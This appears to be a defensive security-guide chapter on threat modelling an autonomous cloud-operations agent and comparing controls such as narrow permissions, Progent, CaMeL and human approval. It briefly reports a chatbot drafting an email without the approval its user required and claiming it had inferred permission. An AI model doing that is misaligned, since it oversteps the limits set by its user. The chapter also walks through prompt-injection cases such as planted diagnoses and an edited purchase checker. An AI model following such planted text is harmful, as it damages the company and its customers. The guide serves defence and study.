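*STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts STRIDE for AI systems, labels lines on their data flows "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries". The label suits the evidence boundary well, since any check on what a text means will sometimes fail. At the action boundary, the provider compares a request with a list of permissions and gives the same answer every time. The shop should therefore rely on the action boundary to prevent its worst outcomes.

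### What to assume about the agent

Two teams with the same drawing can produce very different threat models if they assume different things about the agent, so the shop should write its assumption down. It has four main choices:

- **Reliable.** The agent does what its instructions require, so only misuse can cause harm. This may be fair for a short script, but no evidence supports it for a language model.
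- **Well-meaning but fallible.** The agent tries to do its job, but it can misunderstand the job or believe a lie. Instructions and reminders count as partial protection.
- **Possibly compromised.** An attacker may already control the agent's decisions or hold its credentials. Instructions count for nothing, and the team asks only what the agent's identity is able to do.
- **Possibly adversarial.** The agent itself may look for ways around its restrictions. A second copy of the same model makes a poor reviewer in this case, because it may have the same tendency.

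Researchers most often plan for agent mistakes. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 agent permission systems between April and early June 2026, and ten of them treat the agent as benign but fallible. Six treat outside tools as the adversary, two treat outside data that way, and one treats the agent's provider that way. Some systems fit more than one of these descriptions. Another six state no threat model. One of those six, GuardAgent, is the only system of the 21 that deals with malicious users.

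The systems also differ in what they protect. Twelve are designed to protect the agent's whole course of action, while three are designed only to prevent data leaks. Michael and Roesner recommend that future designs also account for attackers who want to block a service or spend the user's money.

These counts describe a research field, not what companies do. Michael and Roesner started from influential papers, followed their citations to build a pool of 30, and kept 21, of which 12 were preprints. One of the two researchers did most of the labelling. The systems let users set permissions for agents in general, so few were designed for cloud operations.

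Goel's more detailed version of the "benign but fallible" assumption is that attackers can influence what an agent reads but can't change its code, and that the infrastructure works as designed. The tampered Amazon Q extension violates the condition about code, and the flaw in Google's Dialogflow violates the one about infrastructure. A team that adopted Goel's assumptions unchanged would leave both cases out of its threat model.

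The shop can make different assumptions about the agent for different decisions. It can treat the agent as fallible when estimating how often mistakes will happen, and as compromised when deciding on permissions. For actions the shop can't undo, it is sensible to assume that the agent may be adversarial too. This takes little extra work, because withholding a permission protects the shop whether the agent is compromised or adversarial.

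### Threats at each boundary

The team now goes through each boundary three times, looking for misuse, mistakes and agent-specific attacks. Ghosh and colleagues define a threat as an adversary's goal, which would exclude mistakes. The shop instead counts anything that could lead to one of its unacceptable outcomes as a threat.

Some combinations are easy to identify, such as an attack at the evidence boundary, where an outsider plants a false diagnosis in a log. The exercise is worthwhile because it also reveals less obvious ones. For example, an engineer could misuse the agent at the evidence boundary by connecting it to a log full of customers' addresses. At the request boundary, an outsider can attack without writing any text, by causing a burst of errors after every release. The agent might then roll back each release, including one that fixes a security flaw.

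A mistake at the action boundary can make an apparently safe action harmful. For example, a rollback can damage order records, even though engineers think of it as a way to undo changes. If the newer version has changed the format of the records, the older one may misread or overwrite them.

### Ranking by frequency, and by what an attacker could do

For mistakes and honest misuse, a simple formula is good enough:

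expected loss per year = f × c × L

Here *f* is how many times a year the situation arises, *c* is the chance that the controls fail to stop the harm, and *L* is the loss each time they fail.

Suppose the agent misreads old metrics and tries to restart a healthy checkout service 50 times a year. The existing checks miss 20% of these attempts, and each restart costs 12 minutes of sales, or $4,000:

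50 × 0.2 × $4,000 = $40,000 per year

For the planted diagnosis, suppose the text recommends opening the customer database to the internet. The team expects one attempt every two years and thinks that 2% of attempts would get through:

0.5 × 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $20,000 per year

The formula ranks the restarts twice as high as the attack, but the attacker controls *f* and can influence *c*. Someone could send 100 different texts in one night. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, for an expected loss of about $1.7 million. The 2% is also doubtful, because it comes from texts the shop's engineers thought of, and an attacker will look for a better one.

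The attacker can't easily change what the agent's permissions allow, or whether the shop can reverse the result. When someone chooses the input, the shop should therefore rank the threat by

worst loss that the permissions allow × share of that loss the shop can't undo

If the agent has permission to change network rules, the size of the threat is $2 million × 1, because the shop can't take back copied data. Suppose the shop removes that permission and also blocks rollbacks to versions with known flaws. The worst the same planted text can do is then probably to make the agent switch off the fraud check for a weekend, which costs $50,000. These changes make the threat 40 times smaller, and calculating this doesn't require an estimate of how easily an attacker can fool the model.

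*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, offers default scores for reversibility. Reading scores 0.00, deleting something with a way to restore it 0.70, sending an email 0.80 and permanent deletion 1.00. An API call that has the same effect however often the agent repeats it scores 0.25. Opening the database to the internet would also score 0.25, since anyone can switch the setting back. Companies can override the defaults, and the shop should use 1.00 here because it cares about the consequence of the action, which the scale doesn't rate.

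People who score risks with the same formula tend to agree, but the resulting label depends heavily on which formula they use. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied a Google protocol that lets agents make payments. They gave eight outside raters a shared scoring guide and a sample of 25 threats. In 111 of 120 cases, a rater's score put the threat in the same severity band as the original rater's score. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compares two scoring formulas. They ranked agents in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73), but gave them the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. Neither result is evidence that the scores predict real losses.

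Other schemes rate the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions and puts autonomous ones, including those that monitor deployed systems, in its high-risk tier. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels of autonomy, with risk rising at each level. A company with 200 agents could use such a rating to decide which ones need a threat model first, but it wouldn't help the shop decide which threat to deal with first.

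### The finished table

In the first six rows, an attacker chooses the input or the agent itself searches for a way past the controls. These threats are ranked by the worst loss the shop couldn't undo. The other five are ranked by expected loss per year.

| Threat | Source and boundary | Reason for its rank | Control | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted version name makes the deployment tool install an attacker's program | Attack, action | Exposes both customer data and orders | Tool installs only approved releases | Release manager | Request an unapproved version |
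| A planted diagnosis leads the agent to open the customer database to the internet | Attack, evidence | $2 million, and nobody can recall copied data | No permission to change network rules | Cloud platform lead | Send the change with the agent's credentials |
| An outsider causes errors until the agent rolls back a security fix | Attack, request | Up to $2 million if the old flaw exposes data | No rollbacks to versions with known flaws | Security lead | Request such a rollback |
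| After a refusal, the agent uses a colleague's key that it found | Mistake, action | As much as the key allows | No keys in files the agent can read | Owner of each service | Search those files for keys |
| An intruder with an engineer's login tells the agent to switch off the audit log | Misuse, request | Nobody can recreate missing records | Audit log in a separate account | Security lead | Try to switch it off with the agent's credentials |
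| The agent saves a false diagnosis in its notes and later switches off the fraud check | Attack, evidence | $50,000, and shipped goods rarely come back | A person approves any change to the fraud check, day or night | Head of payments | Plant a false note in a test copy |
| The agent rolls back to a version that damages newer order records | Mistake, action | 4 × 0.25 × $60,000 = $60,000 | No rollbacks past a change in record format | Orders team lead | Attempt one in a test copy |
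| The agent restarts a healthy checkout service because of old metrics | Mistake, evidence | 50 × 0.2 × $4,000 = $40,000 | New reading just before each restart | On-call lead | Delay the metrics in a test copy |
| A reporting script borrows the agent's credentials and changes production settings | Misuse, action | 2 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $10,000 | Credentials work only from the agent's machine | Cloud platform lead | Use them from another machine |
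| The agent rolls back the wrong one of two services with similar names | Mistake, request | 6 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $9,000 | Unique service numbers in every order | On-call lead | Give unclear orders in a test copy |
| An engineer connects the agent to logs with customers' addresses, and it copies them into tickets that contractors can read | Misuse, evidence | 1 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000 | No addresses in logs | Data protection officer | Log an invented address and search the tickets for it |

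Each row has one owner, who is responsible for the control and its test. The estimates need owners too. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), whose examples come from trading and lending, the head of the business concerned scores an agent's possible impact and the chief risk officer countersigns. That division makes sense for the shop because its head of sales knows what an hour without checkout costs and its engineers know how often a check fails.

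Many of the tests don't involve the model. If the provider rejects a request to change the network rules, it will reject the same request until someone changes the permission, so one attempt is nearly conclusive. For the old metrics and the unclear orders, the result depends on the model's output, so the team would need about 300 runs without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is under 1%. Between two controls, the team should usually prefer the one whose test needs fewer runs and gives a more certain result.

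The team may also choose not to mitigate a threat. If keeping addresses out of the logs would cost more than $8,000 a year, the team could accept the risk and record why, provided that no law requires it to act.

### Events that reopen the model

A threat model becomes outdated as soon as the agent changes, and the four parts of Goel's description make a convenient list of what to watch:

- **Model:** a new version, including one that the provider introduces without asking.
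- **Tools:** a new tool or plugin, or a new source of data.
- **Environment:** new credentials on the agent's machine, or an update that changes what the shop's software logs.
- **Authority:** any new permission, including one for the deployment tool.

The list should also include changes to the agent's instructions. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for at most $50. Someone has already edited the instructions of the component that compares purchases with the user's request, so it accepts deviations that the context seems to justify. The seller claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation. The component raises no alarm, the user approves, and the seller charges $80. Every signature in the transaction is valid. A team that reviews only code and permissions would have missed the edit, because it changed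 neither.

The team should also reopen the model after an incident, a failed test or the departure of an owner. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends using risk scores partly for this purpose, so that someone looks at what changed when an agent's score moves. The shop doesn't have to redo the whole model each time. A new log source, for example, affects the evidence boundary, so the team can start with that boundary's four rows and then check whether it needs new ones.

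### STRIDE alone and MAESTRO

Several published aids can help the team find threats it has missed. STRIDE works well for threats to the ordinary parts of the shop's system, such as the stolen login, but it helps less with mistakes such as restarting a healthy checkout service.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO for AI agents in February 2025. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, Outcome. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, and a team looks for threats within each layer and between them:

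1. foundation models
2. data operations, including the agent's memory
3. agent frameworks, the software that turns a model's output into actions
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, meaning the other agents, services and people that the agent deals with

The fifth layer needs special care in the shop's case because defenders use telemetry to monitor the agent, and the agent also relies on it as evidence. An attack may therefore enter through the same records that should reveal it.

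Aviv and colleagues tested how much a STRIDE analysis would miss. They used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to the payment protocol. Then they ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. A second model compared the 124 results with the 48 threats. STRIDE-GPT found 19 of them fully and 13 partly, and missed 16. It found no threats outside the MAESTRO catalogue.

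It missed only one of the nine threats about false authority. But it missed four of the ten in which something distorts what the user meant, and four of the seven about accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories.

The comparison favours MAESTRO, because the researchers measured STRIDE against a list they had written with MAESTRO's help. They also tested a program, STRIDE-GPT, rather than an experienced team. Two outside annotators confirmed that the 16 missed threats were valid and distinct, but the researchers didn't recheck by hand whether STRIDE-GPT had missed them. The result is fair evidence that STRIDE alone leaves gaps, but weak evidence of how large those gaps are in a cloud system.

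A team that already uses STRIDE can keep using it. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) describe nine threats to agents and map them to STRIDE's categories. They call MAESTRO and OWASP's early agentic threat model immature and say both offer too little advice on dealing with the threats. They acknowledge that their own framework, ATFAA, rests mainly on theory and a panel of seven experts.

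### OWASP's ten risks as a check

OWASP's list of ten agentic risks is shorter and easier to use. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) summarises it with an example for each risk. The shop can compare the list with its own table.

| OWASP's risk | Where the shop's table covers it |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The planted diagnosis |
| Tool misuse | The rollback of a security fix |
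| Identity and privilege abuse | The stolen login, the borrowed credentials and the colleague's key |
| Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | Nowhere |
| Unexpected code execution | The attacker's program |
| Memory and context poisoning | The false note |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Doesn't apply to a single agent |
| Cascading failures | Doesn't apply to a single agent |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Nowhere |
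| Rogue agents | The colleague's key |

The comparison shows that the shop should add two rows to its threat table, one for a tampered tool or plugin and one for an engineer who approves a harmful change because the agent explains it convincingly.

Four of the shop's eleven threats have no natural place on the list: the damaged order records, the old metrics, the wrong service and the addresses in the logs. All four are honest errors. Nguyen and colleagues mention a deletion of production data caused by a model's false belief, but they put it under "rogue agents". That label might lead an investigator to look for a harmful goal when the agent had only misread the situation.

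### How well 16 frameworks cover agent threats

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks in response to NIST's request for advice on agents. They first compiled a technical description of systems with several agents. They then had a language model propose threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the team organised the threats into 193 items. They scored each framework on every item from 1 (minimal guidance) to 3 (direct and specific).

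OWASP's material ranked highest of the 16 compared, scoring at least 2 on 65.3% of the items. A US Defense Department toolkit and the framework by Narajala and Narayan followed at 62.2% each, and the lowest reached 6.2%.

The 65.3% figure counts indirect guidance as coverage, and OWASP gave direct and specific guidance on only 14.5% of the items. OWASP's lead over the next two frameworks is six items out of 193, which a slightly stricter scorer could reverse. Its entry was a suite of five documents that includes MAESTRO, so readers can't use the study to choose between OWASP and MAESTRO.

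The list of threats is also a weak measure. A language model wrote the first version, and the paper describes a review by only one outside professional. Every item counts equally, so prompt injection, with 7 items, makes up under 4% of the total score, although it accounts for most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated on real products. The model's instructions steered it away from risks NIST had already documented, which presumably lowered the scores of NIST's frameworks. The threats also concern systems with several agents, whereas the shop has one.

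The abstract's claim that no framework covers a majority of any category also appears to be wrong, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category.

The 16 frameworks scored lowest on guidance for non-determinism, where an agent may act differently in the same situation, averaging 1.23 out of 3. This finding is more useful to the shop than the ranking, and it fits what the shop found when it compared OWASP's list with its own table. Published lists can remind the shop of attacks, but it will have to find most of its agent's likely mistakes in its own incident records and tests.

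## Which controls address which source of harm

The shop picked each control in its threat table to stop one threat. Most controls also affect threats in other rows, but none addresses every harm. A rule that blocks a planted instruction may do nothing to stop a dishonest engineer, and a system that restores deleted files can't undo the copying of files.

### Narrow and short-lived permissions

An agent can't take an action it lacks permission for, whether the cause is a careless order, the agent's own mistake or an attacker. AgentCore's original default role granted too many permissions, and so have others. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, gives the examples of a calendar tool with administrator access to a whole workspace and a database reader that can also write.

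Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If a credential lasts *T* hours and someone steals it at a random moment, it will work for another

T / 2

hours on average. With a 12-hour credential that is six hours, about as long as the intruders in Google's September case took to collect thousands of credentials. With a 15-minute credential it is seven and a half minutes.

Short credential lifetimes mainly address theft, because they help only once a credential has left the agent. An attacker who still controls the agent gets a fresh credential whenever the agent does, and a mistaken deletion takes seconds, so it can finish before the credential expires.

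Narrow permissions take work to set up, because someone has to find out what the agent needs, and an agent with too few permissions will get stuck during a night-time outage. They also can't prevent harm an agent does with the permissions its job requires. For example, an agent that is allowed to restart services can restart a healthy one.

### Rules that depend on the task

A role usually stays the same from one task to the next. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that gives an agent a separate set of rules for each task:

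1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values.
2. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. As the agent learns more, a model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not.

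If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Software can limit an agent's calls with rules written for each request, though somebody may have to approve the rules. For a request to restart checkout if necessary, the rules might allow a restart only when the service's name is "checkout". Planted text could still persuade the agent to try to open the customer database, but the software would block the call.

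Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. On AgentDojo, whose tasks involve banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that Progent preserved the agent's success at its users' tasks on both.

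In these tests, Progent approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The results are therefore evidence that the model wrote good rules, not that the approval step works. The rules the model wrote before the agent read any outside text had already reduced AgentDojo's figure to 2.5%. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a company could probably have a person review them.

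*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text might lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver would flag such a change, but only a careful approver would stop it. Progent checks the agent's tool calls but not its written answers, so a false diagnosis can still reach an engineer in a report.

The user's request determines Progent's task rules, so they rely on the user being honest. To guard against misuse, the shop can add fixed rules. Progent applies these first and blocks any call they forbid, whatever the user asks for.

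### Rules learned from normal work

A company can derive rules from what an agent usually does instead of writing them for each request. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 ordinary sessions for each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. Their software learned the order in which each agent used its tools, the values the tools received, and limits such as the hours of operation. It then blocked anything that didn't fit these patterns.

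In the test, AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 malicious or misleading inputs. With so few inputs, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the inputs were also easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs.

AgentGuardian wrongly blocked 8 of 80 legitimate sessions. At that rate, an operations agent handling 40 alerts a day would fail on four. Another six sessions failed because GPT-4.1 made up file names or proposed irrelevant tools. AgentGuardian flagged all six, which suggests that learned rules can catch some agent mistakes as well as attacks.

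The method suits routine work better than outage response. Half of the wrongly blocked sessions had unusually long inputs or processing times, which are common during outages. One of the learned rules allowed an agent to read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, so a similar rule would stop an agent from reading files to investigate an alert at 03:47.

Abaev and colleagues describe the same rule as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but the last part of its pattern accepts any path without spaces that ends in ".txt". A company that uses learned rules should try to bypass them before relying on them.

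### Checks on sequences and on meaning

Several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. An agent may be allowed to read a file of passwords, encode a file and send data to a website, but it shouldn't do all three in a row. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes software that looks for seven such sequences, along with single dangerous commands and attempts to disguise them. The software can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review, and it defaults to review if one of its own parts fails.

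AgentTrust gave the expected answer in 95.0% of 300 test cases and in 96.7% of another 630. Yang revised the rules before measuring the 96.7%, so that result isn't a test on unseen attacks. Accuracy was about 93% for disguised commands.

An agent can follow fixed rules and still make a change that doesn't make sense. The agent that misread the folder name "active" and deleted the backups could have satisfied every rule. For such cases, He and Yu propose a panel of different models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each model can read the proposed change and the evidence but can't alter anything. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles have a veto.

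In tests, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is short compared with most outages. However, these figures exclude ambiguous cases, where the shop would most want a second opinion. An attacker can also plant text aimed at the panel, since its members read the same evidence as the agent.

### Attackers who adapt to a check

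An attacker who knows about a check can look for harm that it permits. Most of the results above come from attacks prepared in advance, so they probably overstate how well these checks would work against a patient attacker.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote more demanding variants to get around checks on agents' tools. These variants led to harm in a much larger share of sessions than the original cases, though the two sets differed. Michael and Roesner also describe checks that rely on a second model as vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

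Such an attacker would probably plant a diagnosis that recommends an allowed rollback to a version with a flaw only the attacker knows about, rather than ask the shop's agent to open the database, which a rule clearly forbids. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The shop should therefore test its rules by giving someone a copy of them and a week to try to cause damage.

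### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents outside text from adding actions to a plan. It does so by having the system plan before it reads:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a program.
2. A second model reads outside text and picks out the values that the plan needs, but it has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each value came from and checks whether the value may go to the next tool.

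Suppose an engineer asks the shop's agent to find the order number in a support ticket and look up the delivery date. If the ticket also contains an instruction to delete orders-db, an agent using CaMeL won't follow it, because the plan comes from the engineer's request and includes no deletion. A parameterised query similarly keeps user input from changing the command. AIOpsShield hides outsiders' text from the agent, whereas CaMeL lets a model read it but does not let that model act.

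CaMeL restricts what outside data can do but doesn't check whether the data is true, so it won't catch a false order number in a ticket. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't address misuse. The planning model can still misinterpret an honest request.

The main drawback is inflexibility. Michael and Roesner note that such designs struggle to adapt while a task is running, and that CaMeL's security policy is built into its architecture, so users can't yet adjust it. FIDES (2025) labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and chooses plans that comply with the labels. PRUDENTIA (2026) builds on FIDES and lets the user override its policy, but it prompts the user on every query, which would quickly tire an engineer.

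### Isolating the code that an agent runs

Agents often write and run small programs, for example to search a large log. Isolation means running such a program in a container or virtual machine that can reach other systems only by approved routes. If the program is faulty or malicious, the damage stays inside the container or virtual machine.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot study of agents that configure networks, separates the effect of isolation from that of the agents' tools. Better tools made the agents more reliable and cheaper to run. They did not change how much damage the agents did to neighbouring customers' networks, because the underlying network already kept the customers apart. The study used one model and only four runs with faults, so the evidence is weak, but the result is unsurprising.

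Isolation doesn't prevent harm done through a route the agent is allowed to use. In Yang's example, an agent sends out a customer database over an approved web connection. The shop can't carry out repairs to production servers in isolation either, but it can run the log-searching program without credentials or a network connection and return only the result to the agent.

Anthropic's incidents showed that isolation also depends on correct configuration. After every change to the isolated environment, the shop should try to reach an outside address from inside it.

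### Undoing a bad change

In STRATUS (2025), several agents repair clouds together under a central rule that a repair must not leave the system worse than before. STRATUS reverses any repair that does, and the agents try something else. According to Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, the ability to undo repairs leaves agents free to choose from many of them but requires saved copies of the system's earlier state. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

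Bindschaedler restricts the agent before it acts. It can propose only seven kinds of action:

- restart a service
- move traffic away from a service
- bring the traffic back
- cut off a faulty dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- add or remove capacity
- restore an earlier configuration

Each action comes with a way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program checks the agent's proposal, carries it out and follows the recovery plan if a step fails. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a table, need separate authorisation from an operator.

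The program also limits which services the agent may act on. It uses records of recent requests to work out which services depend on each other. In data from Alibaba, restarting one service typically affected 8 services and in the worst case 177, so even a restart can affect more services than an engineer expects.

In a simulation with 100 incidents per setting, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 77% of incidents. The rate was 24% for agents limited to the seven actions, and 4% when a second agent reviewed each plan. On a running test application, unrestricted agents caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to the seven actions caused no harm in 30 incidents, or in another 50 with the reviewer. Harm meant that the application became noticeably slower or less reliable for over 30 seconds, so a data leak wouldn't have counted.

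The safety measures slowed recovery. For services that restart automatically within 10 seconds, the agents took about 23 seconds to restore service, mostly because the model took 13 seconds to decide what to do. The shop should leave such faults to the automatic restart.

Undoing a change also can't recover everything. If a bad change costs *r* dollars an hour, the shop notices after *d* hours and reversing it takes *u* hours, the loss is

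r × (d + u) + I

where *I* is the part that nobody can undo. If the agent breaks checkout, which costs $20,000 an hour, and the shop notices after five minutes and needs one more to reverse the change, it loses $2,000. If the agent opens the customer database for the same six minutes and someone copies it, the shop loses $2 million.

Bindschaedler leaves prompt injection and false telemetry out of scope. An attacker could get the agent to restore an old configuration that has a security flaw, because restoring a configuration is one of the seven approved actions. Undo therefore works best against mistakes that someone notices quickly.

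### Coordinating several agents

Li and colleagues designed CloudWeaver for agents that interfere with each other, such as two with incompatible plans for the same virtual machine. It sits between the agents and the provider's API, so it works with whichever interface the agents use.

CloudWeaver keeps a shared record of each resource's dependencies, owner and state, and of who changed it and why. Within that record, each agent session can see only its own resources and those the company has explicitly shared with it, so the agent doesn't have to search through unrelated changes for the ones that matter to its task.

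When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver handles it in five steps:

1. It checks whether the request makes sense in the session's own view, for example whether the network for a new server exists.
2. It works out what the request would change in the shared record.
3. Just before execution, it checks the request again against the current shared record, in case something has changed in the meantime.
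4. It locks the affected resources and reserves any capacity that the request needs.
5. It sends the request to the provider, then updates the shared record and the affected views with the result.

If a check, lock or reservation fails, CloudWeaver doesn't send the request to the provider. It rejects the request, queues it or tries again later. It also tells the agent which resource caused the conflict and what the other session is trying to do.

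The locks follow the structure of the cloud. To create a server, CloudWeaver takes an exclusive lock on the new server and a weaker "intention" lock on the network and region that contain it. Many sessions can hold intention locks on the same network, so they can all create servers there at once. But deleting part of that network requires an exclusive lock on the network, which CloudWeaver won't grant while a session is creating a server there. A single lock on the whole account would also prevent such conflicts, but it would make unrelated work wait.

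Capacity needs a different treatment because two requests can use the same quota as long as there is enough for both. CloudWeaver admits a request only if

capacity in use + capacity reserved + capacity requested ≤ limit

When two agents each request eight of the last ten processors, the first request reserves eight, and the second agent is immediately notified that another session holds the capacity.

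The evaluation so far is preliminary. Li and colleagues ran six Azure operations from three sessions under three policies. Two of the operations added separate sections to the same network, which Azure doesn't allow at the same time, even though it looks harmless.

| Policy | Total time | Operations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| All ready operations at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
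| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver was 23% faster than running one operation at a time and avoided the failure. The researchers also checked its locking method mathematically and proved that sessions can't end up waiting for each other forever. But the test used six operations, which is weak evidence of how CloudWeaver would perform in a company with hundreds of agents, and it didn't include the virtual-machine conflict that motivated the design.

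CloudWeaver also can't show that a request serves an honest purpose. Suppose a planted diagnosis leads the shop's agent to open the customer database to the internet. If the network rule exists, the session has access to it and no other agent is changing it, the request passes every check. The record of the agent's purpose wouldn't help either, because the agent, misled by the diagnosis, would probably enter "restore database connections".

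A narrow view would prevent this attack if it left out the network rules. The protection would then come from the company's decision about what each session may access, as it does with ordinary permissions.

### Approval by a person

A person can notice problems that no rule covers, such as a repair that would interrupt tomorrow's sale. Human approval is therefore useful against all sources of harm, but only if the person has the time and information to judge.

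The first limit on human approval is the reviewer's time. If the shop's agents propose 200 changes a night and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes six hours and forty minutes. If only 6% of the changes needed approval, as with rule changes in the AgentDojo test, the engineer would need 24 minutes. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly, so a shorter queue should also lead to better decisions.

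Commercial products often don't offer this middle course. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked for approval frequently, and the usual alternative was to let another model decide, with little explanation. The Claude chatbot once drafted an email without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval". When asked why, it said it had inferred permission from the user's request.

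Attackers can also target the approval step. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or showed the user one action while the agent carried out another. To prevent this, the approval page should show the exact command, taken from the control plane rather than the agent's summary. The software should then run only that command and request approval again if it changes.

Requiring approval does little to stop a dishonest engineer who approves their own request, so the shop needs a second person to approve exports of customer data. An approver may also miss a false diagnosis that the agent has adopted.

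### Protected hardware

Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. They can also produce a signed statement of which software is running, a process called attestation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses both to run agents on a cloud whose operator may be hostile or compromised.

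This protects the agent from people who control the machines underneath it. Attestation can also reveal that someone has replaced the agent's model or tools with altered versions. It can't reveal that an official release is harmful, as with the Amazon Q extension, because the software would match what the vendor published. It also wouldn't have stopped Alibaba's prompt.

Protected hardware doesn't improve an agent's decisions, so Omega has separate rules for tool calls. In tests of five scenarios with injected instructions, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the rules and never with them. However, the researchers wrote the rules for these particular attacks, and in one scenario blocking the attack depended on the user refusing to confirm the action.

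The attacks still disrupted the agent's work, so blocking an attack doesn't guarantee that the repair gets done. Of the three models tested, the strongest chose the right tool for 99% of requests under normal conditions. When it had read a malicious instruction, that fell to 81% with the rules active and 71% without them.

Omega was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers. The prototype also lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from each other, although the researchers estimate it would add very little delay. For the shop, which already trusts its cloud provider with its customer data, protected hardware is probably less urgent than removing a permission. A bank that doesn't want its provider to be able to read its records may decide otherwise.

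### Strict rules and open-ended diagnosis

Many of these controls set limits in advance on what an agent may do. One objection is that this is impossible for fault diagnosis, because each finding determines the next step. An engineer investigating a slow checkout may start with the web server, find nothing, look at the database and end up at an expired certificate. On this view, a plan written beforehand would be useless, and rules learned from normal operation would block the unusual steps that an outage requires.

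The objection holds for read access but is much weaker for write access. An agent may need to read almost any part of the system to find a fault, but most repairs come from a short list. Bindschaedler lets one agent investigate freely with read-only access and limits changes to the seven actions. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools for every task and kept the tighter rules for all other tools.

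The shop's agent could then read metrics, logs and settings across the whole system. It could restart services and add capacity by itself, but it would have to pass any other repair to an engineer. Some unusual faults would therefore take longer to fix at night, but that delay seems acceptable because the agent's judgement is least tested on them.

Read access can still cause harm, so the more the agent can read, the more the shop has to keep secrets out of its logs and restrict where the agent can send data. Each repair on the short list must also be safe even when the diagnosis is wrong.

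### The controls compared

The ratings below assume that the agent cannot bypass the control. Exceeding the task has its own column because people disagree about whether to class it as an ordinary mistake.

| Control | Misuse | Agent mistake | Agent-specific attack | Agent exceeds its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit damage, unless the job requires the permission | Limit damage | Limit damage, even if the attacker controls the agent | Limit damage without the agent's cooperation |
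| Short-lived credentials | Help against stolen logins | Little effect | Help once credentials have left the agent | Make it less likely that a key the agent finds still works |
| Rules checked before each action | Help if the company sets rules that users can't change | Block actions outside the rules | Block many planted instructions, but not harm within the rules | Block unapproved tools and targets |
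| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | No effect, because it trusts the request | Prevents improvised steps, but not a bad plan | Stops outside text from adding actions, but not false data | Prevents improvised steps |
| Isolation of running code | Little effect on permitted requests | Contains faulty programs | Blocks unapproved routes, but not approved ones | Blocks unapproved routes |
| Undo (STRATUS) | Restores systems, but not copied data | Works well if someone notices quickly | Restores systems, but not copied data | Restores systems, but only those it covers |
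| Coordination (CloudWeaver) | Little effect | Prevents conflicts between agents | Little effect, apart from the limited view | Keeps the agent to resources in its view |
| Approval by a person | Needs a second person | Catches errors that the reviewer can see | Weak if the agent repeats a false diagnosis | Helps if the reviewer sees the exact command |
| Protected hardware | Helps against the cloud provider's own staff | No effect | Reveals altered software, but not planted text | No effect |
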